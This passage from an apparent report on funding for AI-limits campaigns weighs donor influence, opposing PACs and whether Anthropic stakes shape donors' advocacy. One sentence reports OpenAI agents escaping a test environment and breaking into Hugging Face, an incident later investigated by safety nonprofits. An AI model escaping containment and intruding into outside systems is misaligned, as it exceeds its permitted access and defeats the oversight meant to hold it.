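If all six conditions must hold, a 10% chance overall requires an average chance of 68% for each, given that the ones before it have held. The 30% estimate requires an average of 82%. If each condition had a 50% chance, the overall chance would be 1 in 64, or 1.6%. The fourth condition looks much less likely than 50%, because an issue has to displace something like housing or crime to enter a country's top ten. ControlAI first published the appeal with a title claiming a 10% chance of success for $50 million a year. Readers objected that ControlAI gave no reason for choosing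 10% over a much smaller number, and it changed the title.

A small chance of preventing extinction might still be worth $50 million. The argument has a bigger problem in its claim that the campaign would face little opposition. Miotti and colleagues compare the campaign's costs with the roughly $220 million spent in 2020 campaigning on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure on whether drivers for firms such as Uber counted as employees. The firms supplied most of that money because the outcome threatened their business. A ban on superintelligence would threaten the plans of much larger companies.

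Evidence from ControlAI's own supporters suggests that AI companies already have better access to government. According to lgonza, British government records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, compared with about one for ControlAI. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the technology department alone, more than all non-industry groups combined.

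Other critics think that warnings could make things worse. They point out that Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI partly because he feared AI, and argue that governments that come to see superintelligence as dangerous may likewise decide to build it first. A co-writer of the appeal replied that decisions in a democracy involve many people, which favours caution, and that a superintelligence nobody can control would give its owner no lasting power. That reply depends on politicians accepting that nobody could control it. A half-convinced leader might well conclude that the technology is powerful and that a rival must not get it first.

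ControlAI's record in Britain is its best argument for more money. By 5 May 2026, 125 members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures had signed its statement. ControlAI had begun contacting them sixteen months earlier, with no connections and about three staff working on it. That is about 94 signatures a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign that lgonza considers the closest comparison. Members of Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded, wrote the comparison and let ControlAI comment on a draft.

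The statement says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls on the British government to keep its promise of binding regulation of the most powerful systems. It does not mention a ban, so a legislator who opposes one could still sign it. The 125 signatures therefore show support for regulation and concern about extinction, but they are weaker evidence that ControlAI can win votes for the international ban it is raising money to achieve.

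There is also some tension between ControlAI's strategy and its fundraising. Miotti and colleagues warn that governments will ignore calls for a ban if they all come from one small faction. Opponents can easily describe a campaign that takes only large gifts, and doesn't name the givers, as that kind of faction.

### PauseAI

PauseAI says it has spent less than $600,000 since Joep Meindertsma founded it in 2023, and that it has used this money to build national groups in more than 15 countries. ControlAI's proposed advertising budget for one year is at least 26 times that sum.

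In June 2026 PauseAI warned that its money would run out in October. It needed $300,000 a year to keep its paid team and hold two training conferences. With about $1 million it would hire more organisers, a policy director and a fundraiser, so that it would "never again" be "one grant away from closing". With $3.5 million it would also pay for advertising for the first time.

PauseAI depends less on donors than ControlAI does because it has volunteers and paying members, but so far members' contributions cover little of its paid work. The French group has more than a hundred paying members. If each gave €10 a month, the total would be about €12,000 a year, well short of one salary. Yet the group has staff on its payroll and PauseAI calls it self-sustaining, so it must have other income or members who give much more. To raise $300,000 a year at $10 a month each, PauseAI would need 2,500 paying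 members.

Volunteers can contribute time and signatures. The German group has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and 152 professors signed its statement urging the government to support red lines. That work cost donors very little, so a campaign's funding is a poor measure of its support.

For paid staff, the timing of grants may matter as much as their size. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, closed its 2026 rounds between April and July and planned to announce its recommendations between September and November, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. A group whose money ends in October could lose its staff before winning a grant in November.

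The $600,000 does not cover PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own leaders and approach. Some readers of the appeal complained that it left out the two groups' shared history. PauseAI replied that it would say more later, and that describing both groups in one document would add to the confusion. The shared name makes it easy to mistakenly credit one group's donations to the other.

### Stop Killer Robots

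Governments, foundations and member organisations fund Stop Killer Robots, the weapons campaign. Human Rights Watch and several other groups formed the coalition in 2012, when few people outside universities were discussing superintelligence. Many of the founders had already worked on treaties banning landmines and cluster bombs.

Governments that pay for a disarmament campaign usually favour the treaty already. Their grants let them advance a position through an independent group that can criticise other countries more bluntly than a diplomat can. These donors may also take part in the UN talks that the campaign is trying to influence. This gives the campaign a reason to go easy on a donor that backs the treaty in Geneva while its own arms industry develops the weapons. A hostile government can also portray the campaign as working for its donors. The AI campaigns avoid this problem because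 their funders are private foundations, which do not vote on treaties.

State funding can also end for reasons unrelated to the campaign, such as an election or a cut in the foreign aid budget. But it usually leaves a better public record than a wealthy individual's donations, because ministries publish many of their grants and members of parliament can question them about the rest.

Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the coalition in its early years, refuses all government money because it reports on governments' abuses and decided that the risk to its reputation was too great. The coalition accepts government money, but many of its members have their own income, so losing one government's grant would hurt the central office but would not stop the members from campaigning.

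The table sets out what each campaign has published or its funders have confirmed.

| Campaign | Known funders | Latest budget | What the figures leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Longview recommended $2 million over two years for CeSIA (unpaid in December 2025); earlier grants to the other organisers from the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy | $400,000 sought for 2026 | Whether Longview's donors paid; who paid for the 2026 workshops |
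| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Packard Foundation, $450,000 for 2025 and 2026; Jaan Tallinn, $580,000 | At least $150,000 for 2026, from Packard | Who paid for the 2024 Beijing meeting |
| ControlAI | None named in its appeal | $50 million a year sought | Donors' names; current spending |
| PauseAI | Members' dues in France; grants | Under $600,000 in total since 2023; $300,000 a year needed to survive | PauseAI US, which has separate finances |
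| Stop Killer Robots | Governments, foundations, member organisations | No single figure, as members pay their own staff | Members' spending on the campaign |

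## The charge that a few donors manufacture the demand for limits

Most of the groups that campaign for international limits on AI are small, and in June 2026 PauseAI expected to run out of money by October. Critics answer that the campaigns don't need to be large, because the same few donors also pay for much of what surrounds them: fellowships for policy advisers, salaries for journalists, research groups, and the nonprofits that organise open letters. A politician who hears the same warning from all these people will conclude that concern about AI is widespread, when critics think a handful of rich people paid for most of it.

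### The critics' case

The strongest form of this charge is that assessors who share a funder may not be independent, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a senator has no opinion on whether advanced AI is dangerous, and three assessors, who each get such questions right 80% of the time, tell her that it is. She should now be about 98% confident if they reached their views separately, but only 80% confident if two of them are repeating the third. She can't know which is the case unless somebody tells her who paid them.

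Critics can point to real funding in several of these areas. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to cover AI in newsrooms for up to two years. According to *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in the conservative newsletter The Dossier, its fellows have worked at Bloomberg, NBC News, The Guardian and Time, and a significant part of Tarbell's money comes from Coefficient Giving. The Future of Life Institute has also given to Tarbell. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows. Horizon fellows have since worked in the Defense and State Departments and on two of the congressional committees most important to AI rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an eight-week fellowship for experienced online creators, part of a drive by people in AI safety to reach the public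 through influencers and sponsored posts.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes about technology and culture, has done the most to map the network. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes a map of hundreds of groups, from university labs to blogs. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to four donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, now in prison for fraud. She concludes that the movement is top-down and has no real grassroots.

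David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took up her research in November 2025. He called the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and claimed that Open Philanthropy had paid for a worldwide publicity campaign. As evidence he cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries also differ in press freedom, recent economic growth and much else, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of foundation grants.

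The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published much larger totals in 2026, which are covered below. In September 2026 Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, made the case in ideological terms in an essay for The Free Press, an American magazine. He called effective altruism the force behind the AI safety movement and accused its followers of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. The Free Press Journal, an unrelated Indian newspaper, reported that he used Bankman-Fried as a warning that talk of saving humanity can hide self-interest. But Bankman-Fried's fraud is weak evidence about the motives of everyone else in the movement.

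Some critics object most to the international part of the agenda. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* opposes "a U.N. for AI" and a deal with China, and predicts that the leading companies would end up with a cartel.

Weiss-Blatt is right that a few donors supply much of the money, and people sympathetic to AI safety concede part of her conclusion. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the field traditionally excluded the public by design, preferring long blog posts and private meetings with policymakers. But grant maps and tax filings cannot show whether anyone told the recipients what to think. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister".

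### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The most detailed accusation concerns Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after about four months. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", in a thread that has had more than 170 million views. Fortune (2026) reported that within roughly 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. If somebody staged the resignation, they also influenced the debate about international limits.

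Pirate Wires, a technology news site, obtained an email in which a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence tried to book an interview for Coxon on 9 September. DEY also works with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. The same day, a Fox News presenter asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, and he replied "Not at all". This account comes from RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a partisan article that relies on Pirate Wires' reporting.

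If that reporting is correct, Coxon had professional help by the second day and his answer on Fox was misleading. That would not show that the episode was astroturfing, which means presenting a paid campaign as a spontaneous public movement. RedState names nobody who paid for the publicity or for Coxon's opinion. He left before his Anthropic shares vested. Two Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, publicly supported his account and had nothing obvious to gain from embarrassing their employer.

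*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in Stanford's conservative student paper, The Stanford Review, went further and presented the resignation as one step in a plan. Its account starts in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. A week after the companies disclosed this, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of the break-in on 26 August. Coxon resigned two weeks later, and within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down.

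The Stanford Review's evidence that one network arranged all this consists mainly of personal links. People in the article have accounts on the EA Forum, once worked for groups that Coefficient Giving funds, or used to date someone from FTX. In a field this small, almost any two people have links like these. The article also names Tallinn as the current leader of the Future of Life Institute, but Max Tegmark is its president.

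Two of its points are stronger. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, so he had clearly planned the announcement. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, also helped organise the employees' letter, and Encode has received money from the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But the organisers disclosed the nonprofits' support, and the signatories' salaries came from AI companies, which had a great deal to lose from a slowdown.

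A critic could reply that the movement had reached many of these employees before they were hired. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist group that gives career advice, named AI the world's most pressing problem in 2016, according to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*. That influence may well explain some of the signatories' views, but it is different from paying them to hold those views.

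### Adding up the money

Weiss-Blatt's total has grown nearly sixfold in three years. In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's panic about AI, she used public data, including the donors' own websites, to estimate that effective altruists had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014. A second summary came to $883 million. She later wrote on X, in a post that a reader saved to the online collection *Test Information Space*, that both sums left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding that money raised the sums to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. By October 2026 her total was $2.879 billion, about 71% of it from Coefficient Giving.

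Part of that growth comes from including an older gift that the first estimate left out. Buterin gave the institute his cryptocurrency in 2021, two years before Weiss-Blatt made that estimate. The $665 million is the tokens' value on the day of the gift, and the institute got less than that for them.

If the $665 million is still in the October total, Coefficient Giving and Buterin account for about 94% of that total, and all other donors for about $170 million. This supports Weiss-Blatt's claim that very few people supply the money. The idea of a single operation is harder to support, because Open Philanthropy made its last grant to the Future of Life Institute in 2020 and Buterin publicly broke with the institute in 2026.

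Totals like these can mix four kinds of figure: grants that donors have paid, transfers between related charities, recommendations that a donor may never follow, and projections of future giving. Suppose a donor gives $100 to an intermediary funder. The intermediary spends $10 on its staff and grants $90 to a research charity, which spends $60 and passes $30 on to a campaign. If all three gifts are published, they add up to $220, although the donor gave only $100 and the campaign received $30. A careless tally that also counted an adviser's published recommendation for the original gift would reach $320.

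The Future of Life Institute shows how large this error could become. It recorded $665.8 million from Buterin, gave $187.6 million to two related charities, and by the end of 2025 had received $70.5 million back from one of them. Adding those entries would give $924 million, though the tokens raised only about $500 million. Weiss-Blatt's correction on X avoided this mistake by counting the gift once. Timing causes a smaller distortion. Funders tend to announce a multi-year grant as a single sum, as Open Philanthropy did for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, so a total can include money the recipient won't get for years.

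The Bull Moose Project's totals have bigger problems. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blogger's critique, quotes the New York Post's summary that a network centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The pledges are projections, and nobody can yet say which causes they will fund.

Even the $5.9 billion cannot all be for AI, and it probably includes a lot of money for global health. Moskovitz and Tuna had given away more than $4 billion by late 2025, and the largest share went to global health, including malaria prevention, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving also announced $1 billion for charities that GiveWell recommends, most of which work on health in poor countries.

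The Bull Moose Project also reported that the network had given $611 million to political candidates, groups that do not disclose their donors, and AI safety organisations. If that sum is part of the $5.9 billion, it is about a tenth of the total. Even this smaller figure combines donations to politicians with research grants. The Post's example of an AI safety organisation was the Future of Life Institute, an odd choice for a network centred on Coefficient Giving, since the institute relies on Buterin's gift.

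| Total | Who published it | What it mixes together |
|---|---|---|
| About $500 million | Weiss-Blatt, 2023 | Grants for all work on existential risk from AI, without Buterin's gift |
| $1.1 billion or $1.5 billion | Weiss-Blatt, on X | The same kind of grants, plus Buterin's gift at its value on the day |
| $2.879 billion | Weiss-Blatt, October 2026 | About 71% from Coefficient Giving, the rest from other donors |
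| $5.9 billion | Bull Moose Project, 2026 | Apparently the network's giving to all causes, including global health |
| $37.8 billion | Bull Moose Project, 2026 | Pledges, with no money yet spent |

### How much reached the campaigns

Roughly 2% of Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion total went to campaigns for international limits. The Future of Life Institute spent about $46 million on its own work from 2021 to 2025, excluding its grants to others. CeSIA's first-year budget and Longview's recommendation come to $2.3 million, the known grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety come to $1 million, and PauseAI spent $0.6 million. ControlAI does not publish its spending, but $10 million since 2023 would be a generous guess. These add up to about $60 million.

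The estimate is inflated by counting everything the institute does as campaigning for limits. But it leaves out, among other things, PauseAI US, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and any of the institute's own grants that went to other campaigners. Even if the true figure were twice as high, it would be only about 4%.

Coefficient Giving appears to have given these campaigns an even smaller share of its money. Its 71% is about $2 billion, and its only recorded grants to the campaigns are the $1.9 million it gave the Future of Life Institute by 2020, which is less than 0.1%. It also gave $17 million to the Berkeley centre that helped organise the Global Call, all for academic work, and counting that raises the share to about 0.9%. Some of its money may have reached ControlAI or PauseAI without a public record, but it would take another $80 million to raise the share to 5%.

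Most of the rest pays for research and training. Five neighbouring entries on Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants total $2.3 million. Timaeus, a research group, received $1.6 million of that, and the remainder went to a university lab, two sets of training bootcamps and a group that runs a fellowship in EU technology policy. The Stanford Review lists Coefficient Giving among the largest donors to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation also put $30 million into OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, though red lines would restrict the company.

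These numbers weaken the claim that donors spent billions on calls for a ban more than they weaken the argument about the senator. A campaign can quote a researcher, cite an evaluation and get coverage from a Tarbell fellow without paying for any of them, so a donor who supports all three has helped the campaign without giving it money. How much this helps depends on what the researchers and journalists would have said anyway, which grant totals don't show.

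### Concern the donors did not pay for

Campaigners can point to many worried people outside the network. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports that more than 200 economists and AI experts called for action on AI's economic and social disruption in July 2026. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who expects serious job losses, is well known for doubting that AI will do much for productivity, so he is an unlikely recruit to a movement that expects superintelligence. Parts of Trump's political base also distrust the large companies he has sided with, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026).

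The unions and church leaders who backed the Pro-Human AI Declaration have their own members and income, so they hold their opinions independently, though the Future of Life Institute helped to publicise those opinions by paying for the Pro-Human campaigns that followed.

Governments have also started paying for safety work. Canada and Germany committed C$300 million to LawZero, a nonprofit that the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI systems, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. That is several times what the campaigns for limits appear to have spent in total, though LawZero does research, not campaigning.

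Voters were also growing more concerned, though a pollster quoted in thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* still ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in September 2026. Much of that concern is not about extinction. Adelstein told Roytburg that most people's worries are cheating, bias and losing their jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". One petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project, while about 300 people attended the largest AI safety protest up to then.

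This comparison weakens both sides' arguments. If donors had manufactured the public's fear of AI, people would presumably fear what the donors fear and turn up to the donors' protests. But the comparison also means campaigners cannot count everyone who is worried about AI as a supporter of red lines. Someone who signs a petition because of her electricity bill, for example, has not asked for a treaty on superintelligence. The donors probably did little to create the general unease about AI, but they probably did a good deal to turn some of it into a demand for international limits.

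### The money against limits

Opponents of limits have rich backers too. The largest group is Leading the Future, a super PAC, meaning a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections but must name its donors. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) lists $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. The firm is an investor in OpenAI. Other donors include the investor Ron Conway, the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, where Sankar works. That last connection does not implicate Sankar in the group's campaign, though it would by the Stanford Review's standards of evidence.

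Leading the Future opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and wants one national standard in place of state laws. It campaigns on domestic regulation, so not all of its money goes toward opposing a treaty, but anyone it helps elect is unlikely to vote for one.

Leading the Future's totals need the same scrutiny as the critics' figures. In spring 2026 the group announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, calculated from its filings that by mid-October it had spent only $28.4 million and had just over $20 million left. Some of the other $90 million may have gone to affiliated nonprofits or overheads, and some may have been pledges. Brockman withdrew a second $25 million after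 OpenAI's staff objected, and the group reported no new donations in the third quarter.

Election funding on the other side has also grown. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants states to keep the power to regulate AI. The group does not campaign for international limits, and it does not have to name its donors.

The same rules apply to Innovation Council Action, a group that Sacks backs and that planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda. Its funders are not publicly known. Its senior policy adviser, Jordan Schachtel, writes The Dossier, the newsletter that attacked Tarbell for taking a billionaire's money. The Bull Moose Project shares an address with and has financial ties to the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million, according to Pixel Envy.

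Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI companies, has tried to show that the attacks on AI safety groups are themselves an organised campaign. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), an analysis for the website Model Republic, he used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a doomer cult, linking AI safety to the "woke left", and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine became much more common after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts belonged to people at Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz or the White House.

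The method cannot show that these people coordinated. Johnston chose the accounts because they were making the attacks, so his sample cannot show what share of all criticism came from industry. One would also expect a sudden rise after a thread that drew more than 170 million views if every critic had reacted alone. He did not run the same searches on supporters of AI safety, who would probably show a similar rise. Some of the most prolific critics had no known industry ties, as Johnston acknowledges, and a few were on the left. He also concedes that many well-funded groups are working to spread warnings about AI. Johnston and the Stanford Review both infer a plan from who knows whom and when they spoke, so their evidence has much the same weakness.

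Evidence of payment is better, and there is some. A marketing agency working for Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. Wired reporter Taylor Lorenz learned of the offer because the agency approached her. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to share articles, most of which were friendly to the AI industry and some of which attacked "AI doomers".

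Philip Dowdell, who wrote the investigation, followed the shortened links in the influencers' posts. Each link first passed through a tracking address that recorded the influencer and the campaign. Many then led to pages with Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for clicks and sign-ups, in their addresses. Dowdell found at least two dozen such AI campaigns, and only three of the articles they promoted took a cautious view of AI. Most of the posts did not mention payment, but one did and named Build American AI. For the other campaigns, Dowdell could show how the influencers were probably paid but not who was paying them. Urban Legend declined to comment.

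## The charge that the money serves AI companies or their rivals

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to AI safety, were also among the first investors in Anthropic, one of the companies that red lines would bind. Critics suspect them of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to benefit the firms the rules are supposed to restrain. These critics think the donors fund campaigns whose demands would hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. OpenAI has pursued a separate suspicion that its rivals secretly fund the nonprofits that criticise it.

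David Sacks made the best-known accusation of capture in October 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks was accusing the company, so a critic who extends his argument to the donors has to show that they own a large stake in Anthropic, that the campaigns they fund demand rules that would raise its value, and that this is why they fund them.

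### What the donors own

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic*, an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, credits him with the whole sum, but other investors took part. Forbes estimates that he has put in only about $60 million in total, including a second investment in 2022, and that he now owns 1.15% of the company, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. At $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, that stake was worth $15.6 billion, or 260 times what he paid.

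Outsiders don't know the exact size of Tallinn's stake in Anthropic. He told the Estonian business daily Äripäev that his share of the company had shrunk considerably as Anthropic sold new shares to others in several later rounds (*Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini*, 2025). By the time of the listing, estimates of the stake's value differed by billions of euros, according to Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026).

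The share price also fell from $97.17 at the close of the first day to just under $83 a week later, Bourgi reports in *Elon Musk didn’t sell a single share in SpaceX’s record $85.7B IPO*. If Forbes is right about his stake, Tallinn gained about $2.7 billion on paper in a day and lost it within a week. He could not have sold in the meantime because his shares are under a lock-up, an agreement that stops early shareholders from selling for some months after a listing.

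Moskovitz took part in the 2021 round as well. He and his wife Cari Tuna have since moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). The stake's current value depends on when it was valued at $500 million. If that figure was based on Anthropic's March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion, the couple moved about 0.8% of the company, which would be worth about $12 billion at the listing valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. If it was based on the September 2025 valuation of $183 billion, the stake would be worth about $4 billion. Dilution would lower both estimates.

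The transfer means that Moskovitz and Tuna should not get richer if Anthropic does well, but their philanthropy still might. A grantmaker with billions of dollars at stake in one company has a conflict of interest even if nobody there can personally profit. Their grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, is also connected to the company through one of its co-founders, Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and was hired by Anthropic in early 2025. But Karnofsky had earlier sat on OpenAI's board, as Fortune (2025) noted, so the funder has had close ties to both companies.

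Three of the four donors who supply most of the money in Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of the AI safety movement invested in Anthropic. One of the three was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX invested $500 million. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold that stake in 2024 for $884 million to repay customers, so it no longer matters to this charge. The fourth donor is Vitalik Buterin.

### Whether the rules would help Anthropic

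Shares in Anthropic cannot explain why these donors first paid people to warn about AI, because they started doing so before the company existed. Tallinn decided around 2008 that advanced AI could threaten humanity, and he co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, seven years before Anthropic was founded. Open Philanthropy's grants to the institute also came before Anthropic. The shares could still affect which rules the donors prefer now, because some rules would be much better for Anthropic than others.

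Rules that impose a fixed cost on every company are the most likely to favour a big firm. In an invented example, a leading company sells $50 billion of AI services a year and makes $10 billion in profit. Its challengers each sell $2 billion and, at the same profit margin, make $400 million. A new law then requires every developer, whatever its size, to pass safety tests that cost $1 billion a year. Each challenger would lose $600 million a year, so it leaves the market, and the leader gains half of its customers.

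If only one challenger leaves, the leader gains $200 million in profit and spends $1 billion on tests, so the law costs it $800 million. It breaks even if five leave. If ten leave, its profit rises from $10 billion to $11 billion.

The law therefore profits the leader only if many small rivals cannot afford the tests and their customers would switch to the leader. Anthropic has small rivals, but its main ones are OpenAI, Google and Meta, which could pay for any test that Anthropic could. A testing rule might still help Anthropic against them if its models passed and theirs failed, but the result would depend on the test, and a shareholder could not be sure of it in advance.

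California's SB 53 is the law that comes closest to the critics' story. It requires AI developers to publish safety information and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it publicly. Encode, which has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, campaigned for it. So a group Tallinn helps fund and a company he partly owns wanted the same law.

The law's requirements make capture a poor explanation, though. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark defended simple rules with thresholds that protect startups. With a threshold, the small challengers in the example pay nothing and stay in the market, so the leader bears a cost without losing any of these competitors. OpenAI, the supposed victim, said after the bill passed that it could "live with it". Sacks also complained more broadly of a "state regulatory frenzy", and small firms would struggle more than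 large ones to comply with many different state laws. But Clark said Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard and backed the state bill only because Congress had not acted.

A ban on superintelligence would affect the shares very differently from licensing. In the same invented market, suppose investors value the leader at $1,000 billion, of which $400 billion is for the products it already sells and $600 billion is for the far more powerful systems they expect it to build. Licensing that drives out ten challengers raises the company's value by 10%, in line with the rise in its profit, while a ban wipes out the $600 billion. The donor, who owns 1%, would gain $1 billion from the licensing and lose $6 billion from the ban.

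| Rule (invented figures) | Value of the company | Value of the donor's 1% | Change for the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | $1,000 billion | $10 billion | None |
| Licensing | $1,100 billion | $11 billion | Gains $1 billion |
| Ban on superintelligence | $400 billion | $4 billion | Loses $6 billion |

On these numbers, a campaign that raises the chance of licensing by six percentage points earns the donor $60 million on average, and one that raises the chance of a ban by one point costs him the same amount. A donor who cared only about his shares would pay experts to draft licensing rules and avoid anyone who wanted a ban.

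Tallinn has not done that. He sits on the board of the institute that published the Statement on Superintelligence. Most of his published grant priorities would also restrict AI companies. The best support for the capture argument against him is one of those priorities, certificates for data centres, which is closer to licensing and could help an established firm.

Nobody can say how much of Anthropic's real value depends on systems that a ban would stop, but the prospectus it filed in October 2026 suggests that a lot of it does. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core plan as recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The Future of Life Institute signed the September 2026 statement urging governments to restrict recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has also promised to spend around $450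 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of the contracts, so it would still have to pay if governments stopped it from building bigger models.

Anthropic also warned investors that a serious accident anywhere in the industry could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This is weaker evidence, because companies about to go public tend to disclose every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies IPOs, made that point in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

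The capture argument is more serious when it concerns a slowdown that binds everyone. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and the agreement could be enforced, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). A leading company loses less from a freeze than one that is catching up, and it saves the cost of the next model. An Anthropic shareholder could therefore sincerely favour a slowdown and profit from it.

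But the shareholder would have to know which company will be ahead when the freeze begins. Anthropic's position changed within a few months of 2026. thezvi judged that it fell behind OpenAI in the third quarter and recovered only with a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. Treaties take years to negotiate, so a donor who paid for a campaign today to lock in Anthropic's lead could end up locking in OpenAI's.

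Some critics think that the warnings benefit AI companies even if no government acts. They call this "doom marketing", on the theory that customers will want a product that might end the world because it must be very powerful. Nobody has measured what such warnings do to sales, and they plainly have drawbacks. Anthropic told investors that its advocacy on AI policy could expose it to measures that rivals in the same position would not face. *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026), an Italian report on the filing, lists investigations, uneven enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* adds that the executive branch has already shown that it is willing to make trouble for the company. If Anthropic's warnings are a marketing strategy, they have antagonized the government that the company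 would need on its side to get favorable regulation.

### How the donors explain it

Tallinn admits the contradiction in backing Anthropic. He told Semafor (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*) that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", because one more competitor might speed up the race. He defended the investment by saying that his money displaced money from investors who cared less about the danger. He has also told Äripäev that he invests in AI companies simply so that he can be around and talk to the people in them. According to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, CNBC reported that he did not expect to make money from Anthropic, citing unnamed people familiar with the investment.

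Investing to displace careless investors is reasonable when few people are willing to fund a startup. It makes less sense when many investors want to fund the company, because the careless ones buy the next batch of shares. Tallinn's access also seems to have given him little influence. By 2023 he thought his attempt to steer AI by investing in it had failed, and the leading AI companies had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause.

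Tallinn also has little formal power over Anthropic. He did not take a board seat in 2021, and argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at Open Philanthropy, to have it. Since the listing, a single special share has given the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Tallinn's shares are therefore much more likely to influence his campaigning than to let him make Anthropic follow the campaigns.

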